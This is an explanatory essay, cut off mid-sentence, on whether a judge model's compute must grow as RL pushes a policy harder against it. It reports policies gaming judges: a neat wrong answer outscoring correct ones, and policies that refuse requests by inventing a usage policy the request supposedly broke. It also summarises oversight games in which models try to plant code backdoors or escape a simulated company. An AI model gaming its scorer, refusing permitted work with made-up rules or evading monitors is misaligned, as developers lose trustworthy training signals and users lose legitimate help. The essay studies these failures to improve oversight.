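# Whether a judge's compute must grow as a policy is optimized harder against it

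## What the question asks, and the terms it uses

In reinforcement learning, a model called the policy produces answers, each answer receives a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Sometimes a short program can compute the score, for instance by comparing the result of a mathematics problem with an answer key. No such program exists for summaries, advice or open-ended research, so developers use a second model, called the judge. The judge may be a reward model, which developers train to output a score directly, or an ordinary language model with a prompt such as "is this solution correct?".

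Judges make mistakes, and training reinforces whatever scores well, including answers the judge overrates. The harder developers train a policy against a judge, the more thoroughly training finds such answers. The judge, however, usually uses the same amount of compute per answer throughout training. The question is whether a judge with fixed compute must eventually fail, and if so, how fast its compute would have to grow to prevent this.

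### How a judge supplies the reward

Training runs in steps. At each step the policy draws several answers to each of a batch of questions, the judge scores them, and the algorithm changes the policy's weights slightly in favour of the better-scoring ones. The next step starts from the changed policy. A common algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO compares answers to the same question with one another. If the answers in a group receive scores r₁, r₂ and so on, the advantage of answer i is

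Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

and the update makes answers with positive advantages likelier and the others less likely. Many recipes also penalize KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output distribution has moved from a reference version of the policy. The penalty acts as a leash, and some developers leave it off.

In an invented example, a policy is asked how long a train journey lasts if it begins at 9:40 and ends at 13:15, and it samples four answers. Two give the correct 3 hours 35 minutes in a single line, and the judge scores each at 0.6. One gives 22 hours and gets 0.1. The last gives 4 hours 35 minutes with neat working, ends with the words "checked twice", and gets 0.9. The group's mean is 0.55 and its standard deviation is about 0.29, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +0.17 and the neat wrong one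 has about +1.22. The update therefore pushes the policy about seven times as hard toward the wrong answer as toward either correct one.

Over a few hundred steps, neat layouts and the phrase "checked twice" spread through the policy's answers. The average score rises while the share of correct answers drops. This is reward hacking, in which the score rises but true quality, which the score is meant to measure, stays flat or falls. If the judge accepts any answer that scores above 0.5, the wrong answer that scored 0.9 is an accepted error. The judge has then accepted one of the two wrong answers in the group, so its false-positive rate is one half.

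Errors that real judges accept can look just as ordinary. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained small policies with GRPO on grade-school mathematics. In one problem, a policy had to find how many pictures three people had drawn altogether. It correctly worked out 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. A judge with nearly five times as many parameters as the policy scored the solution at 0.82 and accepted it.

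Wang's judges were frozen, meaning their weights stayed fixed while the policy trained against them. Shao and colleagues had already suspected that an old reward model might not suffice as training went on, and they tried a version of GRPO that keeps retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers, with 10% of older data mixed in. Retraining changes which errors the judge makes, but not how much compute it uses per answer.

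To detect hacking, researchers need a measure of true quality that the policy does not train on. In mathematics they can use an answer key. Elsewhere they often use a stronger "gold" judge. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. A high score from a gold judge is weaker evidence than a match with an answer key, because the gold judge is also a model and can be fooled. Some of the policies in that study learned to refuse a request, invent a usage policy that the request supposedly broke, and declare the refusal appropriate, and the gold judge scored these answers highly.

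### Effort per answer

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek's account of how it trained its reasoning models, reports that each training step for DeepSeek-R1-Zero used 32 questions with 16 answers apiece. Training lasted 10,400 steps, which makes about 5.3 million answers. DeepSeek scored them with rule-based checks because it had found neural reward models prone to hacking in large-scale training. If a judge had scored them instead, a run twice as long would have needed twice the total judging compute, even with the same compute per answer.

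So total judging compute grows with training in any case, and nobody disputes it. The dispute is about effort per answer. (Longer answers also cost more to read, which raises the bill without adding scrutiny.)

The judge budget is the compute a judge uses on one answer. Developers can increase it by using a larger model, letting the judge reason before it gives a verdict, or asking the same judge repeatedly and averaging the votes. Liu and colleagues allowed their judge up to 4,096 reasoning tokens, and *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used eight votes per answer. Averaging votes reduces random noise but doesn't correct an error that the judge makes nearly every time. If the judge accepts a particular wrong answer nine times in ten, a thousand votes only measure that rate more precisely.

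Other resources fall outside that budget and might substitute for it. A judge can have tools, so that it runs the code or looks up the source instead of only reading the answer. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) pairs tool-augmented judges with scoring rubrics. A helper model can also point out flaws. In the debate experiments of Kenton and colleagues, the policy itself takes this second role and writes a short critique for the judge, so the help can improve as the policy does while the judge stays the same. Developers can also audit a sample of answers, using a more intensive and trustworthy check of whether each one is correct. If an audit takes a thousand times the resources of an ordinary judgment, auditing one answer in a thousand doubles the average resources used per answer.

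### The question as a function

Write p for optimization pressure, how strongly training pushes the policy toward high scores, and b for the judge budget. Let Q(p, b) be the policy's true quality after training at pressure p against a frozen judge with budget b. The quantity in dispute is the smallest budget that keeps true quality from falling:

b\*(p) = the smallest b for which Q(p′, b) never decreases as p′ rises from 0 to p

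By definition, b\* cannot decrease as p increases, because a budget that holds over a range of pressures also holds over any shorter range. Whether b\* increases, and how, is an open question.

| Shape of b\* | Form | Needed budget after a thousandfold rise in pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | c | Unchanged |
| Logarithmic | c + k·log₂ p | Larger by a fixed amount, about 10k |
| Power law | k·p^α | 1,000^α times as large; about 32 times for α = 1/2 |
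| No finite budget | Infinite beyond some p | No amount is enough |

The way b\* grows affects judging's share of training compute. If b\* is constant, that share stays the same however long the run. If b\* follows a power law with exponent α and pressure rises in proportion to the number of answers N, total judging compute grows as N^(1+α). The compute used to produce the answers grows only as N, assuming constant answer length, so judging eventually takes up most of the total. Logarithmic growth in b\* also raises judging's share, but slowly enough that a developer might hardly notice.

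The definition leaves some choices open. The shape of the curve depends on the unit of pressure, because a curve that is linear in one unit can be logarithmic in another. It also depends on how the budget is spent, since a larger model and a longer chain of reasoning may have different effects for the same compute. "Never decreases" is also only one possible standard, and a run can meet it while the score climbs and true quality stays flat, which still counts as reward hacking. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) uses a rising score with falling task performance as a working signal of overoptimization, but adds that an exploit can be present from the start or leave quality unchanged. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) argues instead for a threshold, where hacking has occurred once true reward drops below a stated level. A developer who only needs the policy to stay above such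 a level could use a smaller budget than b\*, at least for a while.

### Errors that exist and errors that training finds

A judge is ungameable only if none of the answers a policy could give is an accepted error. A judge that survived one training run may still be gameable, because there may be many accepted errors that the policy never produced during that run.

Formal work on a related idea suggests that perfect safety is rare. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov, 2022) calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising the expected proxy reward can never lower the expected true reward. If the policy may be any probabilistic mixture of behaviours, this holds only in trivial cases, such as a reward that is constant or a proxy that matches the true reward up to scaling. The condition is stricter than never accepting a wrong answer. A verifier might accept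 no wrong answers but reject half the right ones, so that a policy that is always right scores 0.5. A second policy that is right only 60% of the time, but whose right answers are always in the style the verifier accepts, scores 0.6. Moving from the first policy to the second raises the score and lowers true quality, even though the verifier has accepted nothing false. *Correlated Proxies* calls the unhackable standard too restrictive, which seems right for practical purposes, because developers run particular algorithms for a finite time and need to know what those algorithms will find.

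Results for frozen critics vary a great deal. In *Unlocking the Critic* (2026), a frozen critic (a model that estimates how likely an answer is to succeed) served as the reward, and its ability to rank right answers above wrong ones showed no significant trend over 310 steps. In *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026), the frozen critic's average value on the training batch rose from about 3 to over 80 while the true success rate fell from 78% to 0%. Better pre-training of the critic did not help; the policy exploited it within a few hundred updates unless the developers refreshed it on the policy's own outputs. This second result may not carry over to GRPO, although at face value it fits the "no finite budget" row of the table. The method passes gradients through the critic, which gives the policy exact information about how to change its output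 to raise the score, whereas GRPO uses only the scores and so searches much more blindly.

A policy can exploit a verifier's error only if it can reach that error. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), which trains one policy against several deliberately degraded verifiers, concludes that the policy exploits a verifier's optimism about behaviour within the policy's reach. Even a reachable error may not cause hacking straight away. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports a simulation in which every condition began with some accepted errors. Correctness fell throughout when their starting share was large, but at the smallest starting share, acceptance and correctness rose together for as long as the simulation ran.

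If true quality holds up during a run, the judge's compute budget was enough for that task at that optimization pressure, but it may not be enough at higher pressure. A drop in true quality shows that the budget was too small, but not that a larger one would have worked.

### What might set the pace

Wang contrasts two hypotheses that recur in the literature about how quickly hacking emerges. The gap account holds that the capability difference between judge and policy determines this speed. Kenton and colleagues give its usual wording, that the problem gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy.

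The judge account holds that the judge's accuracy determines how fast its compute must grow, however strong the policy is. A sufficiently accurate judge could then stay unchanged while the policy improves.

A judge's accuracy and its lead over the policy are hard to separate in experiments, because swapping in a better judge usually increases both. To separate them, an experiment has to vary the policy and the judge independently.

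### Two starting positions

Jesse Hoogland's essay *The Sweet Lesson* (2025) makes the case for growth, arguing that solutions to AI safety should scale with compute. He presents this as a corollary of Richard Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", which observed that general methods able to use more computation tend to win in AI over methods built on human insight. One of his examples is debate between AI assistants, where a longer and deeper debate ought to give developers more confidence that they are encouraging honesty. More compute moves a method toward its ideal limit, so this approach works only if that limit is safe.

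Stephen McAleer has argued that alignment methods must scale with the compute used for reinforcement learning, because capable agents will eventually outsmart the simpler models that monitor them. Brown (2025) presented McAleer's slides in *High-Compute Alignment & Control* but disagreed with this argument, and thought that weaker models may well be able to monitor stronger ones because monitoring is the easier task.

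The opposing position is that more judge compute only delays the point at which the policy exploits the judge's errors, and that b\* becomes infinite at some optimization pressure unless new information comes in. Suppose a program that checks final answers misses some cheating, so developers add a reward model, and later a monitor that reads the policy's reasoning. The policy now trains on the combined score, which is still an imperfect reward. Its errors are probably fewer and harder to reach, but continued training pushes the policy toward them as it did toward the old ones. Updating the judge during training does not fully solve this, because the policy can get fresh feedback from the judge for as long as someone pays for the computation, while the judge's knowledge of what people want comes from a limited stock of trustworthy labels. The argument includes no estimate of the pressure at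 which b\* would become infinite.

Much of the disagreement is about why judges err. The judge that accepted 31 pictures had all the information it needed to get 41, and would probably have caught the error if it had redone the sum. But if the judge that accepted an invented usage policy had never seen the real one, thinking longer might not have helped it recognize the fake.

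## How optimization pressure and judge scrutiny can be measured on one scale

Estimating b\*(p) requires one number for the judge budget and another for the optimization pressure. Operations per answer are the natural measure of the budget. Researchers have measured pressure by KL divergence, compute, the number of scores the policy has received, and Elo ratings. These pressure measures convert into one another fairly well when a developer picks the best of many answers from an unchanged policy, but not when training changes the policy's weights, which is the case that matters here.

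### KL divergence

Let π₀ be the policy before training and π the policy afterwards. For a question x,

KL = the average of ln [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] over answers y from π

The value is zero if training has not changed the policy, and 1 nat if every answer the policy now gives is e (about 2.7) times as probable as it was before training.

For best-of-n sampling, the divergence follows from n alone, and the derivation is short. Give every possible answer a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the starting policy's answers that score below it. A single random answer is equally likely to have any rank. The best of n answers has rank u with density n·uⁿ⁻¹, and this is also the factor by which selection raises the probability of answers at that rank. KL is therefore the average of ln(n·uⁿ⁻¹), or ln n plus (n − 1) times the average of ln u. Under the new density ln u averages −1/n, so

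KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This formula gives 1.84 nats for n = 16 and 5.91 nats for n = 1,000. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used it to chart how true quality changes with optimization, up to n = 60,000, which is only about 10 nats.

The derivation assumes that no two answers tie. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula is in general only an upper bound. In its counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. As n grows, best-of-n picks the better output almost every time, so the true divergence levels off at ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability of the most likely answer is far below 1. Long free-form answers usually meet this condition, but multiple-choice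 answers don't.

The measured optimization pressure also depends on the direction of the divergence. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a bound of n − 1 − ln n with the two policies swapped, which is about 992 nats at n = 1,000. For the same selection, the bound therefore grows logarithmically with n in one direction and nearly linearly in the other.

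A more serious difficulty is that a nat of KL from reinforcement learning is not equivalent to a nat from best-of-n. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed far more KL both to improve true quality and to damage it. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy because it only reweights answers that policy already gives. In reinforcement learning, each update starts from the result of the last one, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of that divergence is unrelated to the score. For example, a policy that drifts from writing "therefore" to writing "so" could add several nats without changing the score or the true quality. A small, well-aimed change can also alter behaviour a great deal while adding little KL.

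For these reasons, Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare optimization methods, although it gives clean trends within one method. They suggest the judge's own score as another measure of pressure. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n looked much more alike when plotted against that score, but reinforcement learning started with a larger gap between score and true quality and then reached a higher peak in true quality.

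KL divergence has no counterpart for measuring a judge's scrutiny. A frozen judge doesn't change, so its divergence from its starting point is always zero. A researcher could compute the divergence between a small judge's verdicts and a large one's, but this would measure disagreement rather than scrutiny, since two careless judges can disagree as much as a careless judge and a careful one.

### Compute

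Compute applies to both the policy's optimization and the judge's scrutiny. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual rule for a model with N parameters. Processing one token takes about 2N operations, because each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition. Training on a token also requires a backward pass, which takes about 4N more, for a total of about 6N.

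A judge with M parameters that reads r tokens, writes w tokens and votes v times therefore has a budget of roughly

b ≈ 2M·v·(r + w)

If a developer stores the computation from reading an answer and reuses it for later votes, r counts only once. For a reward model, w is zero. The last step, which turns the model's internal state into a score, takes very little compute. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) puts it at twice the model's width per answer.

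For the policy, *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) counts 10N operations per generated token for GRPO: 2N to sample the token, 6N to train on it and 2N to run the reference model for the KL penalty. Like many such totals, this one leaves out the judge. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 8N for runs without a reference model.

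Suppose the policy and the judge both have 8 billion parameters and the answers are 1,000 tokens long. The policy's side of the run then takes 8 × 10¹³ operations per answer. A reward model that only reads the answer adds a fifth of that. A judge that also writes 4,096 tokens of reasoning uses about as many operations as the policy's side, and eight votes from that judge use about eight times as many.

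The 2N rule omits a term for attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each token to earlier ones. The ratio of this term to 2N is the context length divided by twelve times the model's width, so for a model 4,096 units wide, the two are equal at about 49,000 tokens. The rule is therefore adequate for a judge of grade-school mathematics, where contexts are short, but it underestimates the compute needed to read a long agent transcript.

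Operation counts also leave out how well a model uses the operations. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits each training run with an S-shaped curve, with separate parameters for efficiency and the final ceiling. In one of its illustrations, a run improves quickly and then levels off, while a slower run overtakes it and ends higher. At equal compute, the two policies have received quite different amounts of effective optimization. Policy size causes a similar problem. Training a 6-billion-parameter policy takes five times the compute of training a 1.2-billion-parameter one on the same number of tokens, yet Gao and colleagues saw almost the same overoptimization in both.

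The same problem arises for judges, whose extra votes may only repeat an error. A judge's budget per answer also excludes the compute used to train it, though each can partly substitute for the other. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured this trade-off in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. For every tenfold increase in training compute, a program needed about fifteen times less compute during play to remain equally strong. If something similar holds for judges, a developer could improve a judge considerably without raising b.

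### Judge calls and feedback bits

Pressure can also be measured in bits of information. Against a frozen judge, the policy learns about the judge's preferences only through the scores it receives. If each score takes one of k possible values, Q answers can produce at most k^Q different sequences of scores, so the scores reveal at most Q·log₂ k bits about the judge.

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts bits this way for real training runs. In one of the company's own experiments, about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each gave at most 320,000 bits, at one bit per answer. The 5.3 million answers in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training gave at most 5.3 million bits. If they had been graded on a ten-point scale, the same answers could have given about 17.6 million bits.

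Some evidence suggests that these small totals are meaningful. Thinking Machines trained models by adjusting only a small add-on to the weights, called a LoRA adapter, and found that even the smallest adapter matched full training in reinforcement learning. That adapter had about 3 million parameters, nearly ten times the number of bits available in the mathematics run.

The true number of bits is usually below the bound. *STRIDE* (2026) notes that a reward cannot carry more information than its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable it is. A judge that accepts 95% of answers conveys at most about 0.29 bits per verdict, because most of its verdicts are predictable. GRPO discards some of this information, since if all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group.

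The bit count measures the judge's exposure but not its scrutiny, because it depends on the judge only through k. A coin toss and a very large model that reasons for an hour both return one bit per verdict. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) offers a quantity closer to a measure of the judge itself, the number of bits that a proxy reward contains about the true reward. This is a lower bound on how much information the designer had to supply. It is relevant to errors caused by missing knowledge, such as not having seen the real usage policy, but it doesn't measure whether a judge applies the knowledge it has.

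Some bits also matter more than others. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) starts from the puzzle that reinforcement learning works so well although it may yield a single number after hundreds of thousands of tokens. Part of the answer may be that a few bits can change a policy's behaviour substantially when the policy can already produce the behaviour in question. Picking one answer out of 1,000 conveys at most ten bits, and it can be enough to bring up an exploit that the policy would otherwise produce once in a thousand tries. A developer therefore can't infer from the bit count how safe a judge is after a million verdicts. The bound also applies only to scores. A gradient, such as the one taken from the frozen critic in the flow-model experiment, contains a number for every dimension of the output.

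### Elo ratings from independent samples

Elo ratings, which come from chess, turn win rates into points. If two players' ratings are r₁ and r₂, the first player's expected share of wins is

1 / (1 + 10^((r₂ − r₁)/400))

A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, or about 91% of games.

Now let one side draw n answers from a policy and the other draw m answers from the same policy, each keeping its highest-scoring one. Together they have n + m answers. If ties are impossible, exactly one of these is the best overall, and since all come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be it. The first side holds n of them, so it wins with probability n/(n + m), at odds of n to m. Setting these odds equal to 10^(difference/400) gives

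Elo difference = 400·log₁₀(n/m)

Drawing ten times as many samples therefore adds 400 Elo, and drawing twice as many adds about 120. This holds for any continuous distribution of scores, so it applies to both easy and hard tasks.

The result roughly matches real play in at least one game, Hex. Jones trained about 200 Hex programs and found that ten times the compute added roughly 500 Elo, and that a program with twice its opponent's compute won about two thirds of games. He noted that this resembles a toy model, which he credits to Paul Christiano, where each player draws one random number per unit of compute and the highest number wins.

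In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) used the 400-point line to measure language-model agents. They gave four agent systems, including Claude Code and Codex, fourteen open-ended problems such as job-shop scheduling and speeding up GPU code. A program scored every solution an agent submitted. Each system had five sessions per problem, of up to 100 million tokens each. They recorded the best score so far at a series of token budgets, treated each system at each budget as a separate player, and fitted Elo ratings to the comparisons. When measuring how fast a system improved, they left out comparisons within a single session, because a best-so-far score can never fall and the larger budget would always win or tie.

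At first, several systems gained more than 400 Elo for each tenfold increase in tokens. With all the problems pooled, every system's gain was below 400 by the largest budgets, so it would have been better to spend further tokens on starting again than on continuing. For the Kimi Code agent on one packing puzzle, restarting became the better choice at 38 million tokens. Accordingly, splitting 100 million tokens into three sessions beat one long session by 264 Elo and ten short sessions by 355. By contrast, in seven programming contests that lasted 10 to 14 days, human contestants gained more from each doubling of time than from the one before.

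One experiment in the study closely resembles a policy being optimized against a frozen judge. Liu, Mang and colleagues trained the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b by reinforcement learning on the packing puzzle, with a reward from the scoring program. Its gain per tenfold increase in tokens rose briefly above the 400-point line, then fell back toward it. In this experiment, at least, treating reinforcement learning as a number of independent samples would have been roughly right. But the experiment covered only one puzzle, with five runs of 6.6 million tokens, and the scorer was a deterministic program. A policy that keeps learning from its history, as the human contestants seem to have done, would exert more pressure than its sample count suggests.

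Elo has a practical advantage over KL as a measure of pressure. A researcher can sample answers from the trained and starting policies and count how often the judge scores the trained policy's answer higher. If that happens 97 times in 100, the odds are about 32 to 1, and training has applied the same pressure as best-of-32. Changes in wording that don't affect the score don't affect this measure. It rises just as fast when the policy exploits the judge as when the policy improves. A measure of pressure should do this, because true quality has to be measured separately anyway.

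The measure doesn't work well when answers tie. If a judge only accepts or rejects, it will nearly always accept both the best of 16 answers and the best of 1,000, so the rating cannot separate them. Very high pressure is also hard to measure directly. At best-of-1,000, the starting policy wins about one comparison in a thousand, so a researcher would have to compare intermediate checkpoints and add up the differences.

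### Oversight as a game

An Elo rating for the judge requires a contest that the judge can win. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) set up such contests between a "Guard", which tries to keep control, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat it. They had many language models play both roles and fitted a separate Elo rating to each model in each role. They then plotted these ratings against the model's general ability, measured by its Elo on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers.

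The researchers model each curve of rating against general ability as three straight pieces. Below some level of general ability, a player is incompetent at the game and its rating is flat. Above that level, the rating rises in a straight line until more ability no longer helps, as with two perfect players of tic-tac-toe, and then it is flat again. All three pieces appeared in a simple counting game, but the researchers often needed only part of the curve for the four oversight games.

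| Game | What the Guard has to do | How ratings changed with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | Guard's rose, Houdini's stayed flat |
| Mafia | Vote out the one hidden enemy among six players | Both rose, Guard's faster |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | Guard's rose slightly, Houdini's steeply |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping its company | Guard's rose, Houdini's stayed mostly flat |

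On the straight stretches, the Guard's chance of winning stays constant as long as both ratings rise by the same amount. If the slopes are m_G and m_H, meaning that a point of general ability adds m_G to the Guard's rating and m_H to the Houdini's, the Guard needs m_H/m_G points of extra ability for every point the Houdini gains. In Debate and Wargames this ratio is near zero, so the same Guard could hold up against stronger Houdinis. In Mafia it is below one. In Backdoor Code it is well above one, so the Guard would have to improve faster than the Houdini. The ratio is high there because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked, though the working ones were no better at escaping notice.

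Engels and colleagues also calculated how often oversight succeeds when developers bridge a large capability gap in steps. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the Guard for the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Adding steps makes each gap smaller but creates more opportunities to fail. With the best number of steps and a general gap of 400 Elo, the calculated success rate was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames.

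The Debate figure of 51.7% looks much better than it is, because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. All four figures also assume that the fitted lines continue and that the steps are independent. The 400-point gap does not correspond to a tenfold increase in samples, because Elo points describe differences within one pool of players and one kind of contest, and voting on Chatbot Arena is a different contest from sampling answers to a mathematics problem.

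In reinforcement learning, the trouble comes from giving a policy thousands of attempts to find a particular judge's blind spots. The Houdinis in these games had no such chance, because the researchers prompted them to defeat the Guard but did not train them against it. Such training could also undermine the Elo ratings, because Elo assumes that strength is transitive. Jones gives rock-paper-scissors as a game in which the ratings carry no information. A policy trained against one judge may fool it every time yet fail against a weaker judge with different errors, and no single number for the policy's strength could predict both results.

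### What an exchange rate would have to state

For plain best-of-n, the measures of optimization pressure can be converted into one another. The table's bits column assumes a judge that scores on a ten-point scale, and the other columns assume a judge that scores without ties.

| Answers sampled and judged | KL divergence (nats) | Feedback (bits, at most) | Elo above a single answer |
|---|---|---|---|
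| 16 | 1.84 | 53 | 482 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3,322 | 1,200 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 199,316 | 1,911 |

Reinforcement learning has no such table, so a researcher has to measure the pressure in each run. Once that is possible, the researcher can look for the onset of hacking, which is the pressure at which true quality begins to fall as the policy is optimized against a frozen judge with budget b. A usable exchange rate would then take the form "multiplying the judge budget by x allows y times more optimization before hacking begins."

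Each shape of b\* implies a different pattern in y. If b\* follows a power law with exponent α, then y is x^(1/α) at every budget; with α = 1/2, doubling the budget allows four times the pressure. If b\* grows logarithmically, y increases with the budget. If no finite budget is enough beyond some pressure, y shrinks toward 1 as the onset nears that limit, and adding judge compute barely raises the onset. If b\* is constant, hacking never begins once the budget exceeds that value.

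The statement has to specify the unit of pressure, because y depends on it. Suppose a better judge moves the onset from 4 nats to 8 in a best-of-n experiment. Then y is 2 in nats but about 55 in samples, because n rises from roughly 150 to roughly 8,100. Measuring pressure in equivalent samples removes this ambiguity and makes y comparable with x, since sampling compute is proportional to the number of samples. The researcher also has to say how the extra judge compute was used.

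At least two onsets have to fall within the range of pressures tested. If the larger judge never fails during the experiment, the result is only a lower bound on y. Two onsets still don't determine the shape of the curve. In an invented example, a judge starts to fail at a pressure equivalent to best-of-200 when it has 1,000 reasoning tokens, and at best-of-3,200 when it has 4,000. A power law with α = 1/2 fits these numbers, but so does a logarithmic curve in which every doubling of pressure requires another 750 tokens. For 16,000 tokens, the power law predicts an onset at about 51,000 samples and the logarithmic curve at about 210 million.

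## Theoretical arguments that a fixed judge will eventually be exploited

These forecasts differ so much because they assume that a judge's errors become rare at different rates as its budget grows. A simple search model, meant only as an illustration, shows the connection. Suppose that a fraction ε(b) of the policy's samples are accepted errors that outscore every honest answer, where b is the judge budget. A search that draws n independent samples finds at least one such error with probability 1 − (1 − ε(b))ⁿ, which is never more than n·ε(b). The risk therefore stays at or below δ whenever

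n·ε(b) ≤ δ

Let ε₀ = 0.01 and δ = 0.1, and measure the budget in arbitrary units.

| How ε depends on the budget | Budget needed for n = 10⁶ | Budget needed for n = 10⁹ | Shape of b\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε₀/b | 100,000 | 100 million | Power law with α = 1 |
| ε₀·e^(−b) | About 11.5 | About 18.4 | Logarithmic |
| Never falls below a floor above δ/n | None is enough | None is enough | No finite budget |

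A very low floor can still matter because the critical level falls as the number of samples grows. It is one in ten million for a million samples and one in ten billion for a billion. A developer could audit a million samples and find no accepted errors, yet a billion-sample search could still find many errors that the judge accepts.

In this model, b\* is constant only if ε reaches exactly zero at some finite budget. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives proof checkers as an example, since they never accept an invalid proof.

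### Which errors a larger budget removes

A judge that runs test cases on a program can produce all three rows of the table, depending on how often wrong programs fail its tests. If a wrong program fails a random test with probability f, it passes b independent tests with probability (1 − f)^b. When every wrong program has an f of at least 0.1, the share of wrong programs that pass all b tests falls exponentially with b. When f is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the share is 1/(b + 1), which falls more slowly because some programs rarely fail a test. When some wrong programs fail only on inputs that the test generator never produces, the share cannot fall below the fraction of wrong programs that are of this kind.

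Majority voting behaves similarly. Suppose each vote on a particular wrong answer independently accepts it with probability q. If q is 0.3, a majority of nine votes accepts the answer only about 10% of the time, and adding votes reduces this exponentially. If q is 0.7, the majority accepts it about 90% of the time, and adding votes pushes this towards 100%. As the number of votes grows, the share of wrong answers accepted therefore approaches the share with q above one half.

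That share can be large. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that, of 11,015 wrong answers to the competition mathematics problems in MATH-500, a third were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Replacing one call to a randomly chosen judge with a majority vote of nine such calls raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers and from 93.1% to 95.5% for right answers. Extra votes lower precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, whenever they multiply the number of accepted wrong answers by more than the number of accepted right ones. On GPQA, which contains graduate-level science questions, the same change cut the acceptance rate for wrong answers by a quarter.

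Using different models as voters helps less than the number of models suggests, because their errors are correlated. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that nine judges from seven model families provide only as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates about 3.5 independent votes for ten open-weight judges. If ρ is the average correlation between judges' errors, k votes are equivalent to roughly k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, which levels off at 1/ρ as k grows. Correlations in subsets of the second panel ranged from 0.13 to 0.28, so even unlimited similar judges would be equivalent to only about four to eight independent votes.

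A larger model or a longer chain of reasoning can lower q for a particular wrong answer, which more votes cannot do. Whether this removes the floor or only lowers it depends on how many of the judge's errors come from careless checking rather than missing information.

The search model also treats ε as fixed for a given judge, which is reasonable for best-of-n but not for training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured the share of scoring criteria that a stronger panel rejected, among those a weak judge said the policy had newly learned to satisfy. The share started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points over training, for policies of three sizes. It counts criteria rather than whole answers, so it isn't the same quantity as ε, but it suggests that training makes exploitable errors more common.

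### Judges that only accept or reject

The model assumes that a wrong answer the judge accepts scores higher than every honest answer. But a yes/no judge gives every answer it accepts the same score, so a wrong answer can at best tie with the correct answers that pass.

Suppose that 30% of a policy's samples are right, and that a verifier accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Right answers that pass then make up 27% of all samples, and wrong answers that pass make up 7%. A developer draws n samples and submits one at random from those that pass. Iyengar's exact formula for the chance that the submitted answer is right is

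(a/s)·(1 − (1 − s)ⁿ)

where a is the share of samples that are right and pass (0.27) and s is the share that pass (0.34). The result is 27% for one sample, 64% for four and 79% for sixteen, after which it barely moves. A long search will almost certainly come across an accepted error, but the share of errors among submitted answers stays at 21% throughout. Best-of-n simply approaches the starting policy conditioned on acceptance, and its KL divergence can't exceed ln(1/0.34), or about 1.08 nats. However many samples the developer pays for, the pressure stops there.

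Iyengar also shows that false positives reduce average success across tasks by at most n times the average false-positive rate, compared with the same verifier without false positives. This bound has the same form as the search model's n·ε, but it only limits the loss from false positives and doesn't predict that success will decline.

Stroebl and colleagues point out that a weak model with unlimited samples may never match one attempt by a stronger model, if the stronger model's accuracy exceeds the share of the weak model's passing programs that are correct. When they gave wrong submissions a negative value, since a hidden bug can be worse than no program, the best number of attempts on a set of programming problems was often five or fewer. Easy problems yield a passing program early, so later attempts increasingly go to hard problems, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong.

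Training against a yes/no judge can do what selection cannot, and raise the share of errors among accepted answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* analyses this with gradient flow, an idealized form of training in which the policy's parameters follow the exact reward gradient in continuous time. Let q now be the share of accepted answers that are wrong, and let s_G, s_H and s_N be the gradients of the log-probability of giving a right answer, an accepted error and a rejected answer. The share q grows exactly when

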